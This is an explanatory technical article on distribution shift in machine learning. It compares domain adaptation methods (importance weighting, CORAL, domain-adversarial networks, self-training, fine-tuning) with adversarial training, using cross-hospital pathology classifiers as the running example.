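# Domain adaptation and adversarial training as remedies for distribution shift, and what they cost in retraining and data

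## What is distribution shift, and what do the two remedies try to do about it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model has to handle in use. It can make a model that did very well in development perform much worse once deployed. Two well-known remedies are domain adaptation, which refits the model to the new data, and adversarial training, which hardens the model beforehand by training it on deliberately worsened inputs. A common complaint is that both require too much computing and data. Whether that is fair depends a good deal on what has shifted.

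*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, includes one for detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes. It consists of roughly 450,000 small square patches cut from 50 digitised tissue slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. A classifier has to predict whether the middle of each patch contains tumour, and the labels come from tumour outlines that pathologists drew by hand. Three hospitals supply the training patches, a fourth is used for choosing settings, and the fifth is the test. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth because its patches looked the least like the others. Laboratories differ in how they stain tissue before scanning it, and earlier work on similar slides suggests that this is the main difference between hospitals.

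Each hospital here is a domain. The three training hospitals make up the source domain, and the fifth hospital, where the classifier has to work, is the target domain.

### Ordinary training and the gap it leaves

The ordinary way to train such a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function $L$ measures how wrong each prediction is, and training searches for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ labelled source patches:

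$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a patch and $y_i$ is its label. The justification for ERM is that the average loss on a large enough sample approaches the expected loss on new data, so a model that lowers one lowers the other. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument formally. It holds only if the new data come from the same distribution as the sample. ERM may still do fine on patches from a fifth hospital with a different stain, but this argument is no reason to expect it.

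In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on fresh patches from the source hospitals, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on patches from the target hospital. For the ERM classifier the two were 93.2% and 70.3%. It is tempting to blame the whole drop on the shift, but the fifth hospital's tissue might simply be harder to read, in which case even a classifier that had trained there would struggle. Koh and colleagues argue that a clean comparison keeps the test patches fixed and varies the training patches. So they moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine, where accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Results scattered a lot between training runs, so the size of that gain is loose, but most of the trouble does seem to come from the shift. (That one slide held about 6% of the hospital's patches, or some 5,000 labelled examples.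 "One slide" is less small than it sounds.)

Distribution shift may remain a problem even for larger and newer models. Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on millions of tissue images, which others use as ready-made feature extractors. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that all ten models tested encoded the medical centre strongly, and that their features predicted the centre more accurately than the cancer type. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* that information about the centre carries through to predictions about whole slides.

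In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) show what that can do in practice. They tested classifiers built on four current foundation models at a second hospital without adapting them. The area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a classifier ranks one class above another, fell only slightly, from 0.86–0.88 to 0.82–0.86. But the share of benign slides that the fixed triage threshold correctly cleared fell from about half to between 0 and 7%. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to differences in image acquisition, which pushed the scores of benign slides towards those of lesions. Because the ranking mostly held, moving the threshold might repair some of the damage, and that is a far smaller job than retraining a network.

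### Three things that can change

Inputs $x$ and labels $y$ have a joint distribution, and there are two ways to split it:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts the common types of shift by which factor changes while the other stays fixed.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons of them. The correct label for a cat is the same in both. Similarly, a pinker stain changes how a tumour looks, but a pathologist would give the same answer at either hospital.

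Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish acquisition shift, where the anatomy is the same but a different scanner or protocol produces the image, from population shift, where the patients themselves differ. Staining differences look like acquisition shift, so one can try to normalise the images. But if the target hospital treats a kind of patient who never appeared in the source data, normalising colours won't supply the missing cases.

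**Label shift** is a change in $p(y)$, the proportions of the classes, while images within each class look the same as before, so $p(x\mid y)$ is fixed. The Dutch benchmark cannot show it, because Koh and colleagues balanced every split to half tumour and half normal. Real hospitals don't have such balanced cases. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases at Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory. Other things equal, a classifier whose training data had Duke's proportions would call cancer too often at Emory. But Emory's patients were also younger, and label shift is unlikely to occur in pure form anywhere. Where it does dominate and the target proportions are known, Castro and colleagues note that one can correct for it without any target images by weighting each training example by $p_{\text{target}}(y)/p_{\text{source}}(y)$.

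**Concept shift** is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, meaning that the same input should now get a different label, even though the inputs may look exactly as before. In the hospital case, it would arise if two centres graded the same tissue by different rules, which is plausible for some lesions. Hernandez and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists agreed with the reference diagnosis in about half of cases of atypia (abnormal growth short of cancer), against more than nine in ten for invasive carcinoma. The boundary between atypical ductal hyperplasia and low-grade carcinoma in situ, for example, depends on whether the lesion extends beyond about 2 mm. Disagreement between individuals is only noise, but if one hospital's pathologists consistently favour the milder diagnosis, the labelling rule has shifted.

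*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest type for any learner, on the ground that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Something has to inform the model of the new relation, and that may well mean new labelled examples. (Tamang and colleagues use the term more widely, to include classes that were absent from training, such as a fox in front of a cat-and-dog classifier.)

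### What each remedy takes for granted

Domain adaptation uses data from the target. The most studied version, unsupervised domain adaptation, combines labelled source data with unlabelled target data. This is appealing in pathology, where slides are plentiful but expert annotation is scarce. The full Dutch collection has 1,000 slides from the five hospitals, and only 50 of them have tumour outlines. The method requires target slides, obtained before or during deployment. The source and target inputs also need to overlap to some degree, and the relation between tissue and label must be the same in both, because a change in that relation can't be detected from unlabelled slides.

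Castro and colleagues also warn that adaptation can fail or even do harm under label shift, when class proportions differ between source and target. This could happen, for example, if half the source patches show tumour but only a quarter of the target patches do. A method that forces the two sets of features into the same overall distribution will then have to match some healthy target tissue with source tumour.

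Adversarial training needs no target data. For each training patch, an algorithm searches for the small change that raises the model's loss the most, and the model then trains on the altered patch with its original label (formally, a maximisation nested inside ERM's minimisation). The engineer caps the size of the change by setting a perturbation budget, usually written epsilon. A typical budget lets every pixel change by only a few shades.

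Choosing that budget means guessing how future data will differ. If the real change at the fifth hospital falls within the set of permitted changes, the training has covered it. But a new stain shifts the colour of the whole slide a long way in one direction, and a set of tiny pixel-by-pixel changes may contain nothing like it. Developers can choose a different set, but only by knowing or guessing how the next hospital's images will differ. A wrong guess is a practical concern. Koh and colleagues cite earlier findings that models robust to artificial image corruptions were not necessarily robust to shifts between real datasets.

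Neither remedy, in its standard form, handles concept shift. Adversarial training keeps the old label on every altered patch, and unsupervised adaptation has only the old labels to learn from.

Both remedies are easily confused with domain generalisation, which trains on several source domains and uses no target data, in the hope that whatever holds across the known hospitals will hold at the next one. The Dutch benchmark in its standard form is a domain generalisation problem. The same algorithm can be used for adaptation or generalisation. CORAL, for instance, penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's features. Its inventors designed it for unsupervised domain adaptation, to compare source data with target data, but Koh and colleagues used it for domain generalisation by applying it among the three training hospitals.

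### Two uses of the word "adversarial"

Despite its name, domain-adversarial training is a form of domain adaptation, and it has little in common with adversarial training beyond the idea of a contest. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't alter the input patches. One part of the network, the feature extractor, turns a patch into a list of numbers, called features. A second network, the domain classifier, uses those features to predict which domain the patch came from. The domain classifier is trained to predict correctly, while the feature extractor is trained to make it fail and still produce features that are useful for finding tumours. If this works, the features contain little information about the stain.

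Adversarial training uses a search procedure that alters a patch's pixels to make the tumour prediction wrong, and it requires no hospital labels or target patches.

Papers use the name "adversarial training" for both techniques. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for handling differences between data sources, has a section titled "Adversarial Training" that covers only domain classifiers. The paper traces the term to the generative networks of 2014, in which two networks compete to produce realistic images, and from there to the domain-adversarial method that Ganin and colleagues published in 2016. A result about "adversarial training" under distribution shift could therefore concern either technique, and the quickest way to tell is to check what the adversary acts on.

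### What each family needs

The table lists the usual requirements and adds two methods related to unsupervised adaptation. Fine-tuning on target labels continues training an existing model on labelled examples from the target hospital. Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it receives.

| Family | Labelled source data | Unlabelled target data | Target labels | Access to weights | Extra compute over ERM |
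|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (baseline) | Yes | No | No | Yes | None |
| Domain generalisation | Yes, from several domains | No | No | Yes | Usually modest: an added penalty or reweighting |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation, including domain-adversarial training | Yes | Yes | No | Usually | Typically a training run for each new target |
| Fine-tuning on target labels | Only for the original model | No | Yes | Yes, to some or all | A further run, often short |
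| Test-time adaptation | Only for the original model | Yes, as it arrives | No | Usually | Small updates during use |
| Adversarial training | Yes | No | No | Yes | Extra passes through the network at every training step |

The "No" entries under target labels slightly understate the need for labels, because they cover only training. Someone still has to choose settings and check whether the remedy worked. Koh and colleagues chose their settings using labelled patches from the fourth hospital. A clinic with no labels of its own cannot directly tell whether an adaptation helped or did harm.

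The complaint about both remedies is that they depend on retraining and on large datasets. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) make the retraining complaint about remedies that act during training, including domain-adversarial training. These remedies tie robustness to a network whose weights can change, "so onboarding a new scanner means retraining". They also need training data that varies between sites, and often a record of which site each slide came from.

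Yet the same study contains a partial counterexample. Working with 5,036 stomach slides from five Korean hospitals, Vanchhay and colleagues kept the foundation model frozen and subtracted each hospital's average feature vector. Ten unlabelled slides were enough to bring in a new hospital this way, with no retraining. However, the method raised the mean AUC of their own classifier only from 0.820 to 0.827, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.10), and the AUC fell at one of the five hospitals. It is clearly possible to do without retraining and large datasets, but it is harder to establish how much accuracy is lost. The loss could easily differ between the remedies, since a hospital that wants to adapt a model is short of target data, while adversarial training uses only source data.

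## How does domain adaptation change a model?

Most domain adaptation methods change one part of the ERM loss. Importance weighting changes how much each source example counts. Feature matching and domain-adversarial training add a penalty that grows when source and target features differ. Self-training adds target examples with labels the model has predicted, and fine-tuning replaces the source examples with labelled target ones. These methods use target data in different parts of the loss, which largely determines how much work it takes to adapt to a new target.

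### Importance weighting

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 labelled road photographs, 900 from daytime and 100 from night, and wants a classifier that detects pedestrians. In use, 20% of the photographs will come from daytime and 80% from night. ERM would average the loss over a set that is nine-tenths daytime, so a model that can't fit both conditions well will mostly fit the day. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of how common such an input is in the target to how common it is in the source:

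$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}, \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\, L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace the method to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000 and give the short derivation behind it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w(x)\,L\big] = \int \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}\, L\; p_{\text{source}}(x)\, p(y\mid x)\, dx\, dy = \int L\; p_{\text{target}}(x)\, p(y\mid x)\, dx\, dy = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[L\big]$$

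The source density cancels, leaving the expected loss on the target. The derivation assumes that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in the source and target, so it is valid under covariate shift but not under concept shift.

If only the time of day has shifted, a day image gets a weight of $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.22$ and a night image gets $0.8/0.1 = 8$. The weights still add up to 1,000, but the 100 night images now account for 800 of that total, matching their 80% share of the target.

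The price is that one night image now counts as much as 36 day images, so a few odd or mislabelled night photographs can sway the result. The effective sample size puts a number on this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900 \times 0.22^2 + 100 \times 8^2} \approx 155$$

Roughly speaking, the weighted average over 1,000 images is as noisy as a plain average over 155 images drawn straight from the target. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, express the same quantity as a share of the sample, here 15.5%, and connect it to a bound on how far the true target loss can exceed the weighted training loss. The bound scales with one over the square root of that share, so in this example it is about two and a half times looser than it would be with no shift. (It also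 assumes that the engineer knows the true weights, which is generous.)

Now suppose the source contains no night images. Then $p_{\text{source}}$ is zero for every night image, so the ratio divides by zero and the weights are undefined. The problem is also practical, because there is no labelled night image whose loss could be increased. If one of the 1,000 source images is a night image, its weight is 800, but the effective sample size is then about 1.6. Formally, the source must cover every kind of input that occurs in the target, and in practice it must cover them reasonably often.

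High-dimensional inputs make the problem worse. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that weighting on more features can never raise the effective share in the underlying population. If the mix of wet and dry roads had shifted as badly as the mix of night and day, and independently of it, the two shares would multiply and only about 24 effective images would remain out of 1,000. A photograph has thousands of features, so Maia Polo and Vicente recommend cutting the number of features before weighting. *Stratified Learning* (2021), citing earlier work, notes that the variance of the weighted loss may rise sharply with dimension.

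The road example is also unusually easy because someone has recorded which images come from night and knows the target's proportions. Normally the engineer has to estimate the ratio from a set of source inputs and a set of unlabelled target inputs. Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the weighted source averages of many features match the target averages. Other methods fit the ratio by least squares, or choose the weights that bring the reweighted source as close as possible to the target in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Kimura and Hino point out that these estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart, which is when they are most needed. The theory has a similar gap, since much existing work assumes either that the ratio stays below some fixed limit or that it is known exactly, according to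 *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

A common compromise is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the day and night weights become 0.47 and 2.83, and the effective sample size rises to 500. This makes the loss less noisy, but night images then carry only 40% of the total weight instead of the correct 80%, so the loss reflects the wrong mix of day and night images. An alternative, relative weighting, replaces the denominator of each weight with a blend of the source and target densities, which caps every weight.

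For label shift, the correction by class proportions that Castro and colleagues describe requires the target proportions, which black box shift estimation recovers from unlabelled data. The engineer runs the source classifier on target inputs and records how often it predicts each class. The classifier's confusion matrix on source data shows how often it mistakes each class for another. The engineer combines the two in a small system of linear equations and solves it for the class weights. This works only if the images within each class look the same in both domains, so it would fail if the stain changed.

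Importance weights can also help choose settings when there are no target labels. In theory, weighting the losses on held-out source examples gives an almost unbiased estimate of target error under covariate shift. However, Kimura and Hino cite experiments in which these estimates were consistently too low.

The whole procedure has to be rerun for every new target, because the importance weights are specific to one pair of source and target distributions and are part of the training loss. A fleet that drives at night only half the time would need different weights and a newly trained classifier, but no new labels.

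### Matching feature statistics

Reweighting the training images can't make up for a lack of night images. Another approach is to change the features instead, so that the classifier receives similar features for day and night photographs.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, is probably the simplest method of this kind. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, begin with features that an existing network has already computed, and normalise each one to have a mean of zero. They then compare covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. If $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the source and target covariance matrices, CORAL looks for a linear transformation $A$ of the source features that minimises

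$$\big\| A^\top C_S A - C_T \big\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. With just one feature this is ordinary rescaling. If a feature has a standard deviation of 2 in the source and 6 in the target, CORAL divides the source values by 2 and multiplies them by 6. With many features, it first removes the source correlations ("whitening") and then imposes the target's ("re-colouring"):

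$$X_S^{*} = X_S\,(C_S + I)^{-1/2}\,(C_T + I)^{1/2}$$

Each row of $X_S$ holds the features of one source image. The added identity matrix $I$ keeps the calculation stable, which matters because there are often more features than images. One then trains an ordinary classifier on the transformed source features with the source labels, and applies it to the unchanged target features. Sun and colleagues argue that whitening both domains fails because the two sets of features are likely to occupy different subspaces. In their tests, moving the source to the target worked better than moving the target to the source.

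The transformation takes very little compute. It took less than a minute on a laptop for 795 source images and 2,817 target images with 4,096 features each.

Later versions build the comparison into the training of the network itself. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, which adds unlabelled data to the benchmark that includes the Dutch hospitals, use the loss

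$$L_{\text{ERM}} + \lambda\Big( \big\|\mu_S - \mu_T\big\|^2 + \big\|C_S - C_T\big\|_F^2 \Big)$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the average feature vectors in a batch of source images and a batch of target images. The penalty needs no target labels, and its gradient changes the feature extractor at every step. The alignment weight $\lambda$ controls the balance. At zero the method reduces to ERM. If it is far too large, the easiest way to lower the loss is to give every image nearly the same features, which match perfectly and are useless for finding tumours.

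Two sets of features can agree in their means and covariances and still have quite different shapes. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a more general measure of the gap. A function called a kernel implicitly expands each feature vector into a longer list, which may include squares, products and higher powers, and MMD is the distance between the source and target averages of those lists:

$$\text{MMD} = \Big\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi\big(f(x_i^{S})\big) - \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{j=1}^{n'} \psi\big(f(x_j^{T})\big) \Big\|$$

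Here $f$ is the feature extractor, $\psi$ is the expansion, and $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of source and target images. With no expansion, the formula is the distance between the two average feature vectors. With squares and pairwise products, it is close to CORAL, as Sun and colleagues note, and a Gaussian kernel includes every power. Kernel mean matching minimises the same kind of distance, but it adjusts the weights on source examples and leaves their features fixed.

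None of these measures looks at classes, so a perfect match overall doesn't guarantee that tumour patches line up with tumour patches.

The amount of work a new target requires depends on the version. The original CORAL requires a new covariance matrix and a new classifier on top of the fixed features, and Sun and colleagues suggest it for targets that change quickly, such as the scenes in a long video. Subtracting each hospital's average feature vector, as Vanchhay and colleagues did, is even simpler, since it matches only the means and leaves the classifier unchanged. When CORAL or MMD is a penalty inside the network's training, a new target usually requires another training run with access to the source data.

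### Domain-adversarial networks

CORAL and MMD specify in advance which differences between domains matter. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues describe in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), instead trains a domain classifier to detect whatever differences exist.

Write $\theta_f$ for the weights of the feature extractor, $\theta_d$ for those of the domain classifier, and $\theta_y$ for those of the label predictor, which uses the same features to predict the class. Let $L_y$ be the average class loss on the labelled source images. The domain loss $L_d$ is the sum of two averages, $L_d^{S}$ over the source images and $L_d^{T}$ over the unlabelled target images. The joint objective is

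$$E(\theta_f, \theta_y, \theta_d) = L_y(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda\Big[ L_d^{S}(\theta_f, \theta_d) + L_d^{T}(\theta_f, \theta_d) \Big]$$

Training minimizes $E$ over $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ and maximizes it over $\theta_d$. The domain loss has a minus sign in $E$, so maximizing $E$ over $\theta_d$ minimizes the domain loss, and the domain classifier gets better at telling the two domains apart. Target images have no class labels, so they affect $E$ only through the domain loss.

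With $\eta$ as the learning rate, each step changes the three sets of weights as follows:

$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \eta\,\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_d}, \qquad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left( \frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f} \right)$$

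Training updates the label predictor to lower the class loss and the domain classifier to lower the domain loss. Only the feature extractor receives both gradients, and its updates lower the class loss but raise the domain loss, which removes the information that the domain classifier was relying on. Ideally, the domain classifier ends up doing no better than chance.

Standard training software adds up all the gradients that reach a set of weights and updates the weights to reduce the loss. Without modification, it would add the domain gradient with the wrong sign, and the extractor would learn features that separate the domains even more clearly. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a fix, the gradient reversal layer, which sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies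 the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass. It has no weights to train, and the rest of the procedure is ordinary gradient descent.

The alignment weight usually starts at zero and rises during training. In the 2015 experiments it followed

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, about 0.46 after a tenth of the run and 0.99 at the halfway point. The reason for the delay is that an untrained domain classifier produces mostly noise. If the extractor followed that noise at full strength from the first step, it could discard information about the classes before the label predictor had learned to use it. The domain classifier itself trained at full strength throughout, so that it would keep pace with the label predictor. Each batch held 128 images, half from each domain.

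Two networks with opposed objectives can be hard to train together. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision*, Sun, Tzeng and colleagues (2019) observe that, unless the two networks are carefully balanced, the domain loss can swing wildly and training can suddenly diverge. They also point out that, without target labels, an engineer has no validation set from the target domain on which to tune $\lambda$ or decide when to stop training.

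Sun, Tzeng and colleagues propose a method that does not use adversarial training. The network learns its main task on the source domain while learning side tasks on images from both domains, such as predicting an image's rotation in quarter turns. Labels for these side tasks can be generated automatically, and because the network must use one set of features to solve them in both domains, the features tend to align. The distance between the average source and target features then falls even though it is not part of the loss, so it can serve as a rough signal for when to stop training. They present this as a rule of thumb with no guarantee. Side tasks that reconstruct pixels, such as colouring in a grey image, helped little and sometimes hurt, perhaps because they train the network to track brightness and other differences it should ignore.

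DANN must be retrained for each new target, because its features have lost whatever separated the source from one particular hospital, and a sixth hospital may differ in some other way. But the finished model is no bigger or slower than an ERM model, since the domain classifier is used only during training.

### Self-training

Self-training is the most direct way to use unlabelled target data. The model predicts labels for the data, called pseudo-labels, and is then trained on them. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation by Optimizing Batch-Wise Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes a shift in the field from early methods that aligned feature distributions, often with a domain classifier, towards self-supervised methods that often use pseudo-labels.

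The loss again has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{pseudo}}$$

where $L_{\text{labelled}}$ is the ERM loss on the source and $L_{\text{pseudo}}$ is the loss on target images against their pseudo-labels.

FixMatch, from Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, is a widely used example. For each unlabelled image $u$, the model first predicts class probabilities $q$ on a lightly altered copy, which the algorithm has flipped or shifted a little. If the highest probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label $\hat q$. The model then has to predict the same label on a heavily distorted copy $\mathcal{A}(u)$. Over a batch of $m$ unlabelled images,

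$$L_{\text{pseudo}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\max q_j \ge \tau\big]\; H\big(\hat q_j,\; p(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_j))\big)$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and the bracket equals 1 if the image passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Each batch in the original experiments combined 64 labelled images with 448 unlabelled ones. The distortion matters because a model that repeated its confident answer on the same image would learn very little.

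Pseudo-labelling can reinforce a model's mistakes. Suppose the fifth hospital's stain makes healthy tissue look dark, and the classifier gives one healthy patch a 97% probability of tumour. The patch passes the threshold and becomes a training example for "tumour". The next update raises the tumour probability for that patch and others like it, so a similar patch previously at 93% may now pass too and reinforce the error. Nothing in $L_{\text{pseudo}}$ can correct this, because all of its labels come from the same model. The labelled source patches might, but few of them have this stain. The threshold selects labels by confidence, and a model is most likely to be confident but wrong on shifted inputs.

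Pseudo-labels are especially risky early in training because, as Sagawa and colleagues remark, most are incorrect while the model's accuracy is low. For an older method called Pseudo-Label, they therefore start $\lambda$ at zero and raise it steadily over the first 40% of training. FixMatch keeps $\lambda$ constant. Sohn and colleagues found that they didn't need to raise it, possibly because a new model's confidence rarely reaches the 0.95 threshold, so most unlabelled images contribute nothing until the model has learned something. But a model already trained on the source may be confident from the first step, in which case the threshold excludes fewer images.

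FixMatch produces its pseudo-labels afresh in every batch, from the same model that is learning from them. Noisy Student works more slowly and keeps the two roles apart. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) describe four steps:

1. Train a teacher model on the labelled images.
2. Have the teacher label the unlabelled images, which it sees undistorted.
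3. Train a student model, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets. During this training, distort the images and randomly switch off parts of the network.
4. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2.

The student minimises the loss on the $n$ real labels plus the loss on the $m$ pseudo-labels $\tilde y_j$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f^{\text{noised}}(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(f^{\text{noised}}(\tilde x_j),\, \tilde y_j\big)$$

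The noise applies only to the student, not to the teacher that produces the pseudo-labels. The student therefore has to match the teacher's output despite the noise, which can make it better than the teacher. Xie and colleagues used three rounds, and Sagawa and colleagues used two when they applied the method to distribution shift.

Noisy Student differs from FixMatch mainly in how long a pseudo-label lasts. Its labels stay fixed until the student has finished training, so a student that starts to go wrong can't corrupt its own labels halfway through. Even the first labels come from a fully trained teacher. Xie and colleagues make this second point against methods like FixMatch, though their concern is that training a model on its own uncertain early predictions keeps it uncertain. The drawback of fixed labels is that a teacher's mistake also lasts the whole round, and the student trains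 on it repeatedly. FixMatch can revise a bad label the next time the image comes up, but it can also make the label worse. It isn't obvious which method is safer under a real shift, but it probably depends on how accurate the source model initially is on the target, since that determines how many errors there are to preserve or amplify.

Neither method was designed mainly for domain adaptation, so some of their details may not suit it. Xie and colleagues, for example, used the same number of pseudo-labelled images for each class because their labelled classes were roughly equal in size. If tumours are rarer at the new hospital than at the old ones, copying that step would give the training set the wrong class proportions.

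Self-training must be repeated for each new target, using unlabelled images from that target. Each round of Noisy Student is a complete training run, though the same source model can serve as the first teacher for every target. A variant called source-free adaptation uses only the source model and unlabelled target data, which could suit a hospital that can share a classifier but not its patients' slides. But it trains without the correctly labelled source examples, which were the only safeguard against errors in the pseudo-labels.

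### Fine-tuning on target labels

If someone can label a few target examples, the most straightforward method is to continue ordinary training on them. Fine-tuning starts from the source-trained weights $\theta_0$ and minimises the average loss over $m$ labelled target examples:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(f_\theta(x_j^{T}),\, y_j^{T}\big), \qquad \text{starting from } \theta = \theta_0$$

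This is ERM on the target except for its starting point, which matters a great deal when $m$ is small. A large network can memorise a hundred patches, so engineers usually take small steps and stop early, which keeps the weights near $\theta_0$ and preserves most of what the model learned from the source. They can also update only a small part of the network, such as the last layer. When target labels are plentiful, the starting point matters less, and they could train a new model instead.

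Fine-tuning is the only one of the five methods that can handle concept shift in general, because it trains on target labels, which reflect the new relationship between inputs and labels. It also starts from the trained model, so it doesn't need the source data.

When the source data are available, one can train on the source and target data together. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* tests this on a small scale with traffic signs, using 100,000 synthetic images as the source and photographs of real signs as the target. The lowest error among the combinations tried came from training on the synthetic images, about 31,000 unlabelled photographs, and 430 labelled photographs, ten for each of 43 types of sign. This suggests that a few target labels can still help when unlabelled target images are plentiful, but the evidence is a single graph, and the paper leaves a thorough check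 to future work.

With simple pooling, the 430 target examples make up only 0.4% of the training set, so if a feature means different things in the two domains, the model will learn its source meaning. Sun, Feng and Saenko describe an older method by Daumé that avoids this by copying features. A source example with features $x$ becomes $(x, x, 0)$ and a target example becomes $(x, 0, x)$. A linear classifier trained on these longer vectors has one set of weights that both domains share, a second for the source only and a third for the target only. If dark tissue suggests a tumour at one hospital and means nothing at another, the domain-specific weights can account for the difference, while cell shape can keep its shared weight.

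Fine-tuning doesn't always require labels from the target domain. In one unsupervised domain adaptation procedure that Sagawa and colleagues tested, they continued pretraining a network on unlabelled target images, using a task that needs no labels, and then fine-tuned it on labelled source images.

Ordinary fine-tuning needs new labels and a new training run for every target. The training may well take less time than a DANN or Noisy Student run, because it starts from an already trained model and uses a small dataset. In pathology, getting an expert to outline the tumours is more likely to be the slow part.

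## When can unlabelled target data help in principle?

Importance weighting, feature matching, domain-adversarial training and self-training all aim to lower a model's error on the target without target labels. Whether they can succeed depends on how the target labels relate to the source labels, and unlabelled data give only limited information about that relationship.

### A bound on the target error

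Much of the theory starts from a bound for two-class problems, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove. Let $e_S(h)$ and $e_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source and the target, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training could produce. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, the bound is

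$$e_T(h) \;\le\; e_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda^{*}$$

The source error $e_S(h)$ is easy to measure on held-out source examples. The divergence $d(S,T)$ concerns pairs of classifiers and how often they disagree:

$$d(S,T) = 2 \max_{h,\,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big| \Pr_{S}\big[h(x) \ne h'(x)\big] - \Pr_{T}\big[h(x) \ne h'(x)\big] \Big|$$

Suppose two tumour classifiers disagree on 3% of source patches and 25% of target patches. Half the divergence is then at least 0.22. The source labels give little basis for choosing between them, but the choice may matter a lot on the target.

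The last term, $\lambda^{*} = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} [e_S(h) + e_T(h)]$, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. (It is unrelated to the alignment weight $\lambda$.) If $\lambda^{*}$ is large, no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well on both domains, and a low source error is a poor guide to the target error.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^{*}$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^{*}$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $e_S(h) + e_S(h^{*})$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

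For the Dutch hospitals, the ERM classifier's error was 6.8% on the source and 29.7% on the target, so $\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda^{*}$ must be at least about 0.23. We can't tell from the two error rates alone how much each term contributes to that sum.

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the divergence because whether two classifiers disagree on an input doesn't depend on its true label. In practice, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its error rates on the two domains sum to $s$, the estimate is $2(1-s)$, which is 0 for a classifier that does no better than chance and 2 for a perfect one. DANN's domain classifier plays essentially the same role during training.

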